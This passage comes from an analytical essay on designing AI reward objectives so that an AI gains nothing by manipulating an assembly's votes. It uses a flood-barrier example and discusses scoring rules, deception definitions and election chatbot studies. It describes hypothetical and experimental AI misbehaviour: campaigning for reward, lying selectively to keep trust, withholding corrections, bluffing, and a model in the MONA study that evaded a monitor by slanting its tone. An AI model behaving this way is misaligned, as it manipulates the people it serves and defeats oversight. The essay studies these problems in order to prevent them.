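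Testing whether votes can be manipulated is different from testing whether they are stable. When researchers tell a model to win votes, or train it to, they measure how far votes give way to deliberate pressure. El and Zou's campaign experiment, described earlier, was of this kind, though its voters were simulated. To test stability, researchers have to give the model some other job and see whether votes move anyway. A large effect in the first kind of experiment is a good reason to cut the path through the vote, but it doesn't show whether cutting it will be enough.

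Farquhar and colleagues point out that one harmful accident shows that a system is unstable, while stability seems hard to prove and is a matter of degree. A city can realistically hope to show that its AI's unintended influence is too small to worry about.

### How a city could check its AI

The first part of the check needs no voters. The designers can give the AI two versions of the same file on the assembly, which differ in which members are listed as undecided but not in the forecast vote or the questions members have asked. An AI that gains nothing from votes has no reason to treat persuadable members differently. If it gives the undecided members special attention in its briefings for both versions, the cut has probably failed. The designers should look at each group of members separately, since Williams and colleagues' model gave most users proper advice while exploiting the 2% who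 responded to harmful encouragement.

The second part uses the idea of changing the prize. Before the AI goes into service, the developers train two copies with the path-specific objective. One has the usual reward table, which gives more points to a barrier, and the other has a table that gives more points to no barrier. Each copy then writes a briefing from the same facts and engineering plans. The city randomly assigns residents to read one of these briefings or a paper by the clerks, and asks them how they would vote.

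Let $m_{\text{yes}}$ be the support for a barrier among readers of the first copy's briefing, minus the support among readers of the clerks' paper, and let $m_{\text{no}}$ be the same difference for the second copy. Then

$$\text{slant} = \frac{m_{\text{yes}} + m_{\text{no}}}{2}, \qquad \text{pull} = \frac{m_{\text{yes}} - m_{\text{no}}}{2}.$$

The slant is the movement that happens whichever result earns more points. The pull is the movement towards the result that earns more. In percentage points, the results might be:

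| $m_{\text{yes}}$ | $m_{\text{no}}$ | Slant | Pull | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | The AI still campaigns for reward |
| +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 | A side effect, such as the story of the flooded family |
| +5 | +1 | 3 | 2 | Both |

A pull that is clearly above zero shows that the cut has failed. The AI may be influencing the forecast or gaining through a bypass such as the waived inspections, or the scoring model may have credited the wrong variable. The test doesn't show which, but in each case the AI should stop briefing members until the designers find the cause, though it can carry on with the engineering.

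If there is a slant but no pull, the cut may be working, but the vote isn't stable enough for the city to rely on the cut. The city could have its clerks edit the briefings, or the designers could add the small penalty discussed earlier.

With support near 50%, the city would need about 2,450 readers per briefing to have an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. An assembly of 100 members is far too small, because if half of them read each briefing, the difference in support between the halves would have a standard error of 10 points.

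The developers should also train a pair of copies with the ordinary objective and run the same test on them. The test should show these copies influencing votes. If it doesn't, either the models are too weak to sway votes or the test is too crude to detect their influence, and finding no influence from the path-specific copies means very little.

Q-learning gave mixed results, so one training run per table isn't enough either. If one run in ten produces an AI that campaigns, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will produce one. At least 29 runs are needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

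Once the AI is in service, the city can't reverse its reward table, but it can keep a comparison group. In each vote, a random half of the members could receive the AI's briefing and the other half the clerks' paper. Forty votes in an assembly of 100 would give 4,000 individual votes and a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for the difference between the halves. The real error would be larger, because the same people vote each time and often follow their party. Members also talk to each other, which spreads the AI's influence to the other half, so the comparison would underestimate it.

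A comparison within one assembly also misses any effect the AI has already had on all its members. If several cities plan to adopt the system, they could do so in random order, and researchers could compare the early adopters with the cities still waiting. This would detect gradual drift over several years, provided the waiting cities don't use the same model through another service.

After deployment, the AI's reward will depend more on some votes than on others, and the city can use this difference to check whether the cut has worked. In the assembly example, persuasion raises the chance of a yes by 30 percentage points but means giving up an engineering improvement worth 1 point on average. Under the ordinary objective, persuasion therefore raises the AI's expected reward only if a yes is worth at least 3.3 points more than a no. If the AI's briefings move members towards the option with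 more points when the difference is above that threshold, but not when it is below, the designers should suspect that the cut has failed.

This is weaker evidence than a pull in the earlier test, where both copies worked from the same facts, so honest briefings would have been much the same. In real votes, members may move towards the option with more points because the AI has told them something true about it. To check this, the investigators would have to read the briefings and ask members what they had learned.

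## When the AI's useful work is informing the voters

In the examples so far, the AI's useful work was engineering, and its persuasive briefing left members no better informed. The designers therefore lost little by giving the AI no credit for changing the vote. They lose far more when the AI has information that members need before they vote.

Suppose the assembly's AI learns in advance whether the river will rise. Members approve the barrier if the AI reports that the river will rise and reject it if the AI reports that the river will stay low. If the AI sends no report, they vote yes half the time, as before.

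| Report | River rises | River stays low | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Barrier: 16 | No barrier: 8 | 12 | 7 |
| None | Barrier half the time: 8 | Barrier half the time: 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Reversed | No barrier: 0 | Barrier: 4 | 2 | 7 |

A true report is worth 5 points more to the city than silence, and a reversed report is worth 5 points less. The report affects the city only by changing the vote. Once the designers substitute the default vote, the city gets a barrier half the time whatever the AI reported, so a true report, a reversed report and silence all score 7.

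If writing a report lowers the agent's score by 0.1, the agent stays silent, because it scores 7 for silence and 6.9 for reporting. If it can spend the time on better engineering instead, it does so and scores 8, although a true report would have given the city 12. The cut therefore loses 4 points on the designers' scale, compared with 0.8 in the original example.

### Why every report gets the same score

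The same thing happens whenever every directed path from the AI's action to its reward passes through the protected variable. The formula in Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues holds that variable, $Z$, at its default, which leaves an action $a$ with no route to the reward, so

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}(\epsilon) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

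This is true for every value of the chance term $\epsilon$, so it is also true on average.

A better forecast of the default vote doesn't help, and neither does a different default. If the designers make a true report the default action, the default vote always suits the river and the score rises to 12. But the score is 12 whether the agent tells the members the truth, stays silent or misleads them with a reversed report.

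If actions also carry penalties that don't depend on the vote, the agent chooses the action with the smallest penalty. When the penalties are equal, a language model that usually tells the truth may keep doing so out of habit, but training on this score wouldn't correct the model if it stopped.

A second route from the report to the reward restores some incentive, though not necessarily to be truthful. Suppose residents also read the report, and a flood warning leads them to carry their belongings upstairs, which saves 1 point if the river does rise. A true report then scores 7.5. A report that warns of a flood every time also scores 7.5, because carrying things upstairs in a dry year loses no points on the designers' scale. The agent therefore has a reason to warn people of floods, but not to tell them when the river will stay low.

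### When the ordinary objective rewards a false report

The true report scores highest under the ordinary objective, so designers might keep counting the AI's influence on votes whenever its job is to inform people. This works only if their reward table ranks the assembly's options correctly for each state of the river.

Suppose they add 6 points whenever the city builds a barrier, perhaps to count the construction jobs. A barrier is then worth 22 if the river rises and 10 if it stays low:

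- True report: $0.5 \times 22 + 0.5 \times 8 = 15$
- Always reporting that the river will rise: $0.5 \times 22 + 0.5 \times 10 = 16$

So the agent always predicts a flood. When the river will stay low, this false warning raises the agent's score from 8 to 10. Any bonus above 4 has the same effect, because doing nothing when the river stays low scores only 4 points higher in the original table.

How bad this is depends on what the city really values. If the original table was right and the bonus was the mistake, the city averages 10 with the false warnings, which is better than the 7 from silence but worse than the 12 from true reports. But if the designers also overlooked the riverside district, so that a barrier beside a low river is really worth −12, the city averages 2 with the false warnings, which is worse than the 3 from silence. True reports would still give it 12.

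Members would also notice if every report predicted a flood. They would then stop relying on the reports, go back to voting yes half the time, and ignore true warnings too. An agent that planned several votes ahead would therefore tell the truth often enough to keep their trust and lie when lying would gain it the most, which would be harder to detect than constant lying.

Designers who leave the path open have to trust their table for every situation the AI might report on, and if they trusted it that much, they would have little need for the members' judgement.

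### Ballot systems and mistaken briefings

A cut also gives the AI no reason to look after the vote itself. Suppose the AI maintains the assembly's electronic ballot system, and ballots sometimes go missing if it skips a routine check. Missing ballots can change the result, but the designers score the AI on a default vote in which the system worked, so they don't affect its score. If running the check lowers its score by 0.1, the AI skips it.

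The AI also has no incentive to correct its own mistakes. Suppose it sends members a cost estimate with a missing digit on Monday and finds the error on Tuesday. A correction can help the city only by affecting the vote, so it scores no better than saying nothing. Updating the forecast solved the problem with the steel order, but it doesn't help here because Tuesday's forecast describes members who have already read the wrong estimate.

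Even the small tie-breaking penalty suggested earlier discourages the correction. If the default action on Tuesday is to send nothing, and telling members the correct cost would lower support by 10 percentage points, a penalty of 0.01 per point makes the agent lose 0.1 for telling them. The designers could make "correct any known error" part of the default action, so that the penalty would favour the correction. But they would then need a forecast of how members would vote once the error was corrected, and they may not know about the error.

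An older proposal for shutdown buttons, called utility indifference, has the same weakness. Stuart Armstrong suggested compensating an agent for being switched off, so that it expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined the idea. The compensated agent has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any systems it builds will shut down. A path-specific objective uses a default vote instead of compensation, but an AI that is indifferent to the result of a vote will also be indifferent to whether the vote works.

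### Eight ways to judge influence on a changing person

Designers could avoid much of this if they could credit an AI for good influence but not for bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight possible objectives for an AI that serves one person and found serious problems with all of them.

In their model, a person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The AI's actions can change both the world and $\theta$, so a person may later come to approve of something they now object to.

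In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob objects to the theories and rates seeing them at −100. If he sees them anyway, he becomes a believer and rates seeing more at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him if it has at least three steps, since $-100 + 100 + 100$ is positive. No policy is best by both Bob's initial and later reward functions, and we can't tell from the numbers which one should count, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates practising the piano until he learns to enjoy it.

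| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, about everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock people into their old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping them judge better |
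| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Inaction is often the only choice |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | The AI ignores later harm and can do less |
| Privileged reward | That of one reward function the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | That of every reward function the person could come to have | Inaction is often the only choice |

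If the AI is judged by someone's initial preferences, it can't change the standard by changing those preferences later, but it is also bound to whatever the person wanted at the start. Suppose Bob already believes the theories when the designers record his preferences. The AI will keep showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it will convert him back, because his recorded preferences favor that. Recording his preferences again each year may not help, since he will ask for more of the theories as long as he believes them.

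The natural shifts objective instead uses the preferences a person would have had without the AI. This allows for some change, but it gives up on the AI helping people beyond what they would have managed alone. It can still reward influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI, he never becomes one and never stops wanting to. An AI that follows this wish encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he would still want to be a poet if he had never tried.

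Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence because every optimal policy changes Derek's preferences. Their definition doesn't require the AI to gain from the change itself, so it is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive and closer to Carey's impact incentive.

They list Farquhar and colleagues' method as similar to the natural shifts objective, but the two treat votes differently. The natural shifts objective scores events by people's default preferences, but their real, influenced choices still determine what happens. An AI scored this way could get credit for talking members into approving a barrier, if their uninfluenced preferences favoured having one. It would also get the full 12 points for a true report about the river. The path-specific objective for the assembly replaces the vote as well as the standard for judging it, so the AI gets no credit for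 either the persuasion or the report.

The constrained objective forbids the AI from changing how $\theta$ develops. Because $\theta$ includes beliefs, a true report would break this rule just as a lie would. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", allows influence if nobody the person could become would object. Write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of doing nothing and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ as judged by $R_\theta$. The AI may follow $\pi$ only if

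$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could reach.}$$

The AI must choose a policy that passes and that can't be improved for one $\theta$ without making things worse for another. A tutor could pass this test if the pupil would be glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, the sceptical Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory, which leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

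Limiting how far ahead the AI plans isn't a reliable solution either. It rules out influence that takes many steps, but it can also keep the AI from accounting for influence's later harmful effects. Clickbait, for instance, gains clicks now and loses readers' trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will use it. A briefing can sway a vote within days, so an AI could campaign without planning very far ahead.

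### What changes when the person is an assembly

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a group, with the changing reward functions representing its combined preferences. Many of the same problems would follow. An assembly may want different things before and after a briefing, and it isn't obvious which preferences we should use to judge the briefing. An AI designed to pursue the last assembly's priorities might try to steer the next assembly back towards them.

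The unanimity test would be strict here too. Suppose it covers every majority that could form in the assembly, and one possible majority opposes all barriers, valuing each at −10. Both a true report and silence lead to a barrier half the time, so this majority values both at −5 and the report passes the test. But if silence led to a barrier only 40% of the time, this majority would value silence at −4 and veto the report. By the designers' table, the true report would average 12 and silence 6.4, so the veto would leave the city 5.6 points worse off.

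A new difficulty is that majority votes may not produce the consistent ranking of outcomes that a reward function requires. In the earlier example with three equal groups of members, every option loses to one of the others. No set of numbers can reproduce that cycle, so no $R_\theta$ can represent that assembly's preferences.

In other respects an assembly is easier to deal with than a single person. Members whom a briefing failed to persuade can still criticise it, whereas Bob's sceptical self can't object once he has become a believer. An assembly also has rules about how members may try to change each other's minds, such as notice periods and a right of reply. Designers can use these rules as a guide to which influence members accept, as long as the AI has no say in writing them.

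### Statements and notes that people rate

Some existing systems depend on a group's judgement of what they write. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes one, the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a small group might agree on. Each participant first writes an opinion on a question of public policy, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A reward model then uses each participant's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines these predicted rankings to select a draft, which participants criticise and the system revises. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

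A cut could go in two places on the path from a draft to its score. The first is where the draft changes participants' opinions. The system already blocks most of this influence, because it predicts from opinions people wrote before seeing any draft. By the revision stage, though, participants have read one statement, so their criticisms may partly reflect its influence.

The second part runs from the wording of a draft to people's approval. The reward model learned from rankings by people who had read the drafts, so it may favour wording that wins people over without representing them any better. Designers can't cut this part and keep the system useful, because if they held approval at its default, every draft would get the same score.

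Community Notes on the social network X raise a similar problem. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes too, while people continued to rate them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues propose training the AI writers on these ratings. They warn that polished but misleading notes could win approval if ratings don't track accuracy closely enough. Requiring agreement across political camps makes one-sided persuasion less useful, but it doesn't stop a false claim that appeals to everyone.

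Here, cutting the path from the note through the raters' judgement to the reward would give every note the same score if the rating is the reward. If the designers instead reward what readers learn, they can hold the decision to publish at its default and still give the AI credit for informing readers whenever a note appears. The AI would then have no reason to charm the raters. But the designers would have to measure whether readers had learned something true, which is what they were relying on the raters to judge.

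### Chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections

Chatbots inform far more voters than either of these systems do. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a September survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found that about one in five US voters consulted chatbots about election news and voting. The Pew Research Center's October figure was lower, with 8% of adults saying they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

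Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reported that figure alongside a Yale University study of how people use chatbots when choosing a candidate. In the weeks before the vote on 3 November, about 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini their own questions. All of them used a chatbot at least once a week, so they don't represent voters in general. Most asked for basic facts, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate.

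The answers depended heavily on what the user had revealed. When users asked for a recommendation without giving their views, only Grok made one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The researchers point out that the chatbots' own questions affect what users reveal, and therefore what the chatbots later recommend. The study didn't establish whether the recommendations suited the users or changed anyone's vote.

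Princeton researchers found far fewer recommendations in ordinary ChatGPT accounts. For CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), a browser extension sent fixed questions from the accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races. Some questions stated a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to these. A week after the election, with 167 users and the questions in the past tense, it named one in 34 of 616.

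The Yale figure is probably so much higher because people there held real conversations. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), all five chatbots tested at first declined to recommend candidates. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a list that matched their stated politics, every chatbot except Gemini supplied one. A single-question test can therefore miss most of a chatbot's influence.

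AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* summarises British research in which conversations with AI improved people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did. Macdonald (2026) reports that a voting-advice chatbot also had large effects on knowledge in experiments with nearly 2,900 young voters who had no party affiliation.

The information can also be wrong. NPR reports that in October tests by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD judged that 12% of answers to its general questions in English could meaningfully mislead people.

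Designers need to know what a chatbot's reward depends on before they can decide which path to cut. These studies give no reason to think that any company rewards its chatbot for who wins an election. If none does, the diagram has no arrow from the vote to the reward, and cutting the path through the vote would change nothing.

A more likely path runs through the user's opinions. Developers have trained chatbots on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2025, and an answer that changes what people think can change how they rate later answers. Cutting this path would mean scoring the chatbot as if users held the opinions they would have had after some default answer. The chatbot would then gain nothing by making people more partisan and so easier to please.

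The cut wouldn't stop a chatbot from gaining by agreeing with what people already think, because agreement can please users without changing their opinions. One voter told NPR that ChatGPT spoke well of whichever side he leaned towards. In the Princeton audit, letting ChatGPT use its memory of past conversations shifted its answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations before the election. But that shift may have nothing to do with reward, since a chatbot that remembers someone's interest in childcare might select different facts for that person.

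A stricter cut would also hold users' beliefs at their default, so the chatbot would get no credit when a user learned something true. This is the same problem as with the flood report. Designers don't need such a cut for registration deadlines and polling places, because they can check those answers against official records. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding such records to ChatGPT with help from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials.

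Comparisons of candidates are harder to check, because a chatbot can slant them by choosing which true facts to include. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a test in which researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. The researchers used developer access, and the consumer versions declined the same question. But OpenAI's model also searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime. Designers have no official record they can use to decide which of those issues a voter should hear about first.

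## Rewarding good advice without rewarding the result of the vote

When the vote is held at its default, a true report about the river scores the same as a false report or no report. So if the city wants its AI to inform members, the designers have to reward the briefing in a way that doesn't depend on how members vote.

### Scoring forecasts for accuracy

One way is to check the AI's forecasts against the river. Before the vote, the AI gives a probability $f$ that the river will rise. The designers later set $y$ to 1 if it rose and 0 if it didn't, and the AI scores

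$$1 - (f - y)^2.$$

An AI that knows what the river will do scores 1 for saying so, 0.75 for a forecast of 50% and 0 for saying the opposite. If it is unsure, it still gets the best average score by giving the probability it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when honesty is the only way to get the best average score. A flat fee of five dollars doesn't qualify because, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, it gives an expert no reason to lie but no reason to be accurate either.

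The accuracy score depends on the forecast and the river. The river doesn't depend on the vote, so no path runs from the briefing through the vote to the score, and the incentive to influence members doesn't return. Mistakes in the designers' reward table don't affect it either. With the mistaken bonus of 6 points for any barrier, the ordinary objective favoured predicting a flood every time. The accuracy score still favours truthful forecasts, which average 1, over always predicting a flood, which averages 0.5.

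The AI also has engineering to do, so the designers have to weigh forecasting against engineering. Suppose they multiply the accuracy score by $w$, add it to the path-specific objective, and count silence as a forecast of 50%. An AI with time for only one job scores $7 + w$ for a true forecast and $8 + 0.75w$ for better engineering, so it makes the forecast if $w$ is above 4. The designers must judge the value of information to choose $w$, but they don't have to judge how members should vote.

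This fails if the AI can influence what it forecasts. An AI that controls the sluice gates and doesn't know what the river will do scores 0.75 for an honest forecast of 50%, but it can score 1 by opening the gates and forecasting a flood. Forecasting the vote itself would create the same problem. If a neutral briefing leaves the chance of a result at 50%, an honest forecast scores 0.75 on average. A persuasive briefing that raises the chance to 80% increases that average to 0.84, so the AI would campaign for whichever result it could make more certain.

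Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows, in a model of this kind, that strictly proper scores fail to deter experts from manipulating the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), find that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scores that bring this report as close as they like to the expert's belief, but they can't do this when there are more than two.

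### Forecasts of what each option would bring

Besides what the river will do, members will want to know how likely serious damage is with a barrier and without one. A single forecast of damage can't provide this, because it affects the vote, which affects the damage. If the AI predicts serious damage, members build the barrier and the prediction turns out wrong.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the pandemic in which no forecast can be correct. If the forecast is for many infections, officials order social distancing, which keeps infections low, but if it is for few, they do nothing and infections rise.

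The solution is to make a separate forecast for each option. These forecasts have right answers as long as the AI's report affects the damage only through the vote, and no hidden factor influences both the vote and the damage. The first condition fails in the earlier example, where residents read the flood warning and carried their belongings upstairs, because the report also affected the damage in a way that didn't depend on the vote.

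Even when it does hold, the city can check only the forecast for the option it chose. Suppose the AI is certain that a barrier would prevent serious damage and thinks there is a 50% chance of serious damage without one. Members vote for the barrier half the time if the AI reports that 50% chance, and 80% of the time if it claims the chance is 90%.

| Forecast of damage without a barrier | Chance of a yes | Score after a yes | Average score after a no | Overall |
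|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.918 |

The exaggerated forecast is less accurate, but the city tests it less often. The AI steers members towards the barrier only because it can predict that option perfectly. An AI that knew more about leaving the riverbank alone would exaggerate the dangers of building. Since there is usually more data on the status quo, this score may well favour doing nothing.

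Othman and Sandholm described the problem in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. One option has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest and the decision-maker picks the better option, it averages −0.69. If it claims the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the other one and the adviser averages a higher score, −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can rule this out if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

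### Lotteries, rivals and recommendations

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who wants a strict incentive for honesty about every option must give every option some chance of going ahead. Imagine two advisers who agree about everything except an option that the city will never choose. Any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so no report can be the best one for each adviser alone. (A lone adviser allows a few exceptions, which Chen and colleagues consider unlikely to be useful.)

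If every option has some chance of going ahead, the designers can divide the accuracy score by the probability of the option that went ahead. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

In the flood example, an honest AI now averages

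$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{0.5} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.75}{0.5} = 1.75,$$

and an exaggerating one averages

$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{0.8} + 0.2 \times \frac{0.59}{0.2} = 1.59.$$

The chance of a yes cancels out, so the AI gains nothing by changing it. These scores are exactly twice what the AI would get if the designers held the vote at a 50% default and scored both forecasts. The division therefore has the same effect as cutting the path through the vote, and the city can do it with real results instead of a simulation.

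But the city must know the true chance of each result after the members have heard the forecast. If it divides by 50% whatever the AI says, an honest AI still averages 1.75, but one that exaggerates averages 1.84. In a real assembly, nobody knows the true chance. The city could set it by following the vote 95% of the time and doing the opposite the other 5%, but it would build one in twenty of the barriers that members had rejected. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a bad enough option at random, and that in machine learning very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. A lottery is more realistic for small matters, such as which of two pumps to try first.

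Lotteries do work for software that can commit to them. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper scores for decisions to train simulated agents that each had part of the information.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a study of small loans, describes a case where no lottery is needed. The lender funds the borrowers who look most likely to repay, but advisers are uncertain enough when they report that honesty is still strictly best. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though. The AI in the flood example doesn't know how members will vote either, and the undivided score still rewards exaggeration.

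Hudson avoids the lottery by using two or more forecasters and scoring each one against the others. Suppose the city has two AIs, each scored on its own accuracy minus its rival's. Both are certain about the barrier, so they tie at zero after a yes vote. If one claims 90% damage without a barrier while the other honestly says 50%, the first scores $0.59 - 0.75 = -0.16$ on average after a no vote, so exaggerating can lower its score but not raise it. If both exaggerate, either one can raise its score by switching to the truth. According to the paper's abstract, training on this kind of score in a toy environment made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

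Hudson's main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one forecaster knows something its rival doesn't, the incentive to steer can return. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert, who is rewarded for improving the forecast, knows that solar's real chance is 1/3 and agrees about wind. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert instead says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. An assembly's AI could likewise steer members towards the option it knows more about than its rival does.

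Chen and colleagues also consider paying an expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting each one, for example with a share of the company's profit. This requires no lottery. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score makes the adviser's forecasts honest as well. The arrangement works well for a company that knows it wants profit. For the assembly, it amounts to the ordinary objective, because the designers would have to specify what the outcome is worth and reward the AI for getting it. The method also requires preferences that a utility function can represent, which the assembly whose majority preferences formed a cycle doesn't have.

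### Counting only the votes that follow from true reports

Designers could instead have the score count the AI's influence on the vote through some beliefs but not others. The score could let members' beliefs change when the AI tells them something true, while holding their preferences and any beliefs that come from false statements at their defaults.

With the original reward table, this method favors a true report about the river, which the full cut could not do. A true report scores 12, while a reversed report scores only 7, the same as silence, because its score is computed as if beliefs had stayed at their default.

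The result is less good if the table is wrong, as in the version that gives any barrier an extra 6 points. When the river will stay low, telling the truth leads members to reject the barrier, which scores 8. Silence leads them to approve it half the time, which scores $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9$. A false flood warning also scores 9, compared with 10 under the ordinary objective. An AI that reports floods and otherwise says nothing averages 15.5, while one that always tells the truth averages 15. So the partial cut stops the AI from gaining more by lying than by staying silent, but it still gives the AI a reason to withhold facts that would turn members against the barrier. Members who understood this would take silence as a sign that the river will stay low, but such inferences are much harder when a briefing covers fifty facts and leaves out fifty more.

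To apply such a cut, designers also need a definition of deception. Ward, Everitt and colleagues gave one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built it into a training method. It says that one agent deceives another about a claim if three things are true:

- The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
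- The second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- The first agent doesn't believe it.

The definition is based only on behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would act differently after seeing that the claim was false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

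Sahbane and colleagues tested two methods on two small games. In the first game, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack it only if it is weak. A weak agent gets 1 point for retreating and 2 points for not being attacked. Ordinary training teaches it to bluff by standing its ground. With a path-specific objective that leaves out the effect of its move on the opponent's decision, it learns to retreat honestly.

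In the second game, an agent sees a number and sends a signal to a player, who must bet on the number. The agent scores when the bet is right, except that one time in ten it can score more by misleading the player. The signal is the agent's only way to score, so the path-specific agent learned nothing, as in the flood report example.

The other method, called shielding, did better. It starts from a policy known to be honest and switches to a higher-scoring policy only if the new one doesn't deceive anyone in any possible situation. In the second game, the shielded agent learned to send the true number every time. According to the paper, the games are simple enough to solve by hand. Checking every possible situation may be impossible in a realistic setting.

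In the assembly, a shield would reject the policy of always predicting a flood, because members would act as if they had seen the river rising even when the AI knows it will stay low. But the shield would accept the policy of reporting floods and otherwise saying nothing. After silence, members vote yes half the time, which isn't how they would act if they believed a flood was coming, so under the definition they have no false belief.

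Neither the shield nor the partial cut prevents selective emphasis. Suppose the AI knows ten relevant facts, five for the barrier and five against it, and a briefing has room for five. If it picks the five favourable facts and the chance of a yes rises to 80%, the score under the partial cut is 8.8, the same score as the persuasive briefing got under the ordinary objective. Every sentence in the briefing is true. Designers could say that members now hold a false belief about the overall balance of evidence, but the designers would then have to specify the right balance, which is close to specifying the right vote.

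Tone can influence a decision just as selection can. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to handle invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

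The model hardly ever triggered the penalty, but its decisions still depended on nationality. In one example, an applicant earned about $61,500 a year and spent about $61,100. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but very little disposable income when an otherwise identical applicant was English. An assembly's AI could similarly give members every fact on the file and still signal to them how to vote.

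### Rewarding advice that people approve of

The main purpose of MONA is to stop a model from learning plans like this one, in which an early step sets up a reward for a later one. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is myopic because each action earns credit only for its own reward and never for what comes later. To keep the system from being short-sighted, an overseer looks ahead and adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful. With $s$ for the present state, $a$ for the action, $r^I$ for the immediate reward and $r^A$ for the approval, the system learns to choose

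$$\arg\max_a \; r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).$$

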